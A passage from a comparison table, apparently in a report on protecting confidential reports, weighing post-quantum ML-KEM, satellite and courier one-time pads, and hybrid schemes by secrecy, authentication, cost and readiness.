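| Post-quantum software alone | Good unless someone breaks ML-KEM, which would also expose recorded reports | Signature | Signature and log | Very low | Ready now |
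| One satellite and a one-time pad | Lasting against outsiders, but the operator can read reports | Signature, plus a tag the operator could forge | Signature and log; the satellite adds nothing | Tens of millions of euros a year | Shown in experiments; no neutral service |
| Two rival satellites with their keys XORed | Lasting unless both keys leak | Signature, plus a tag neither operator could forge alone | Signature and log; the satellites add nothing | About twice as much | Several years |
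| Courier and a one-time pad | Lasting unless someone copies the disc | Signature, plus a tag the reader could forge | Signature and log; the courier adds nothing | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | Ready once governments agree on visits |
| Courier's secret combined with ML-KEM | Good even if either one fails, as long as AES holds | Signature, plus a tag the reader could forge | Signature and log; the courier adds nothing | Less, with yearly visits | Ready once governments agree on visits |
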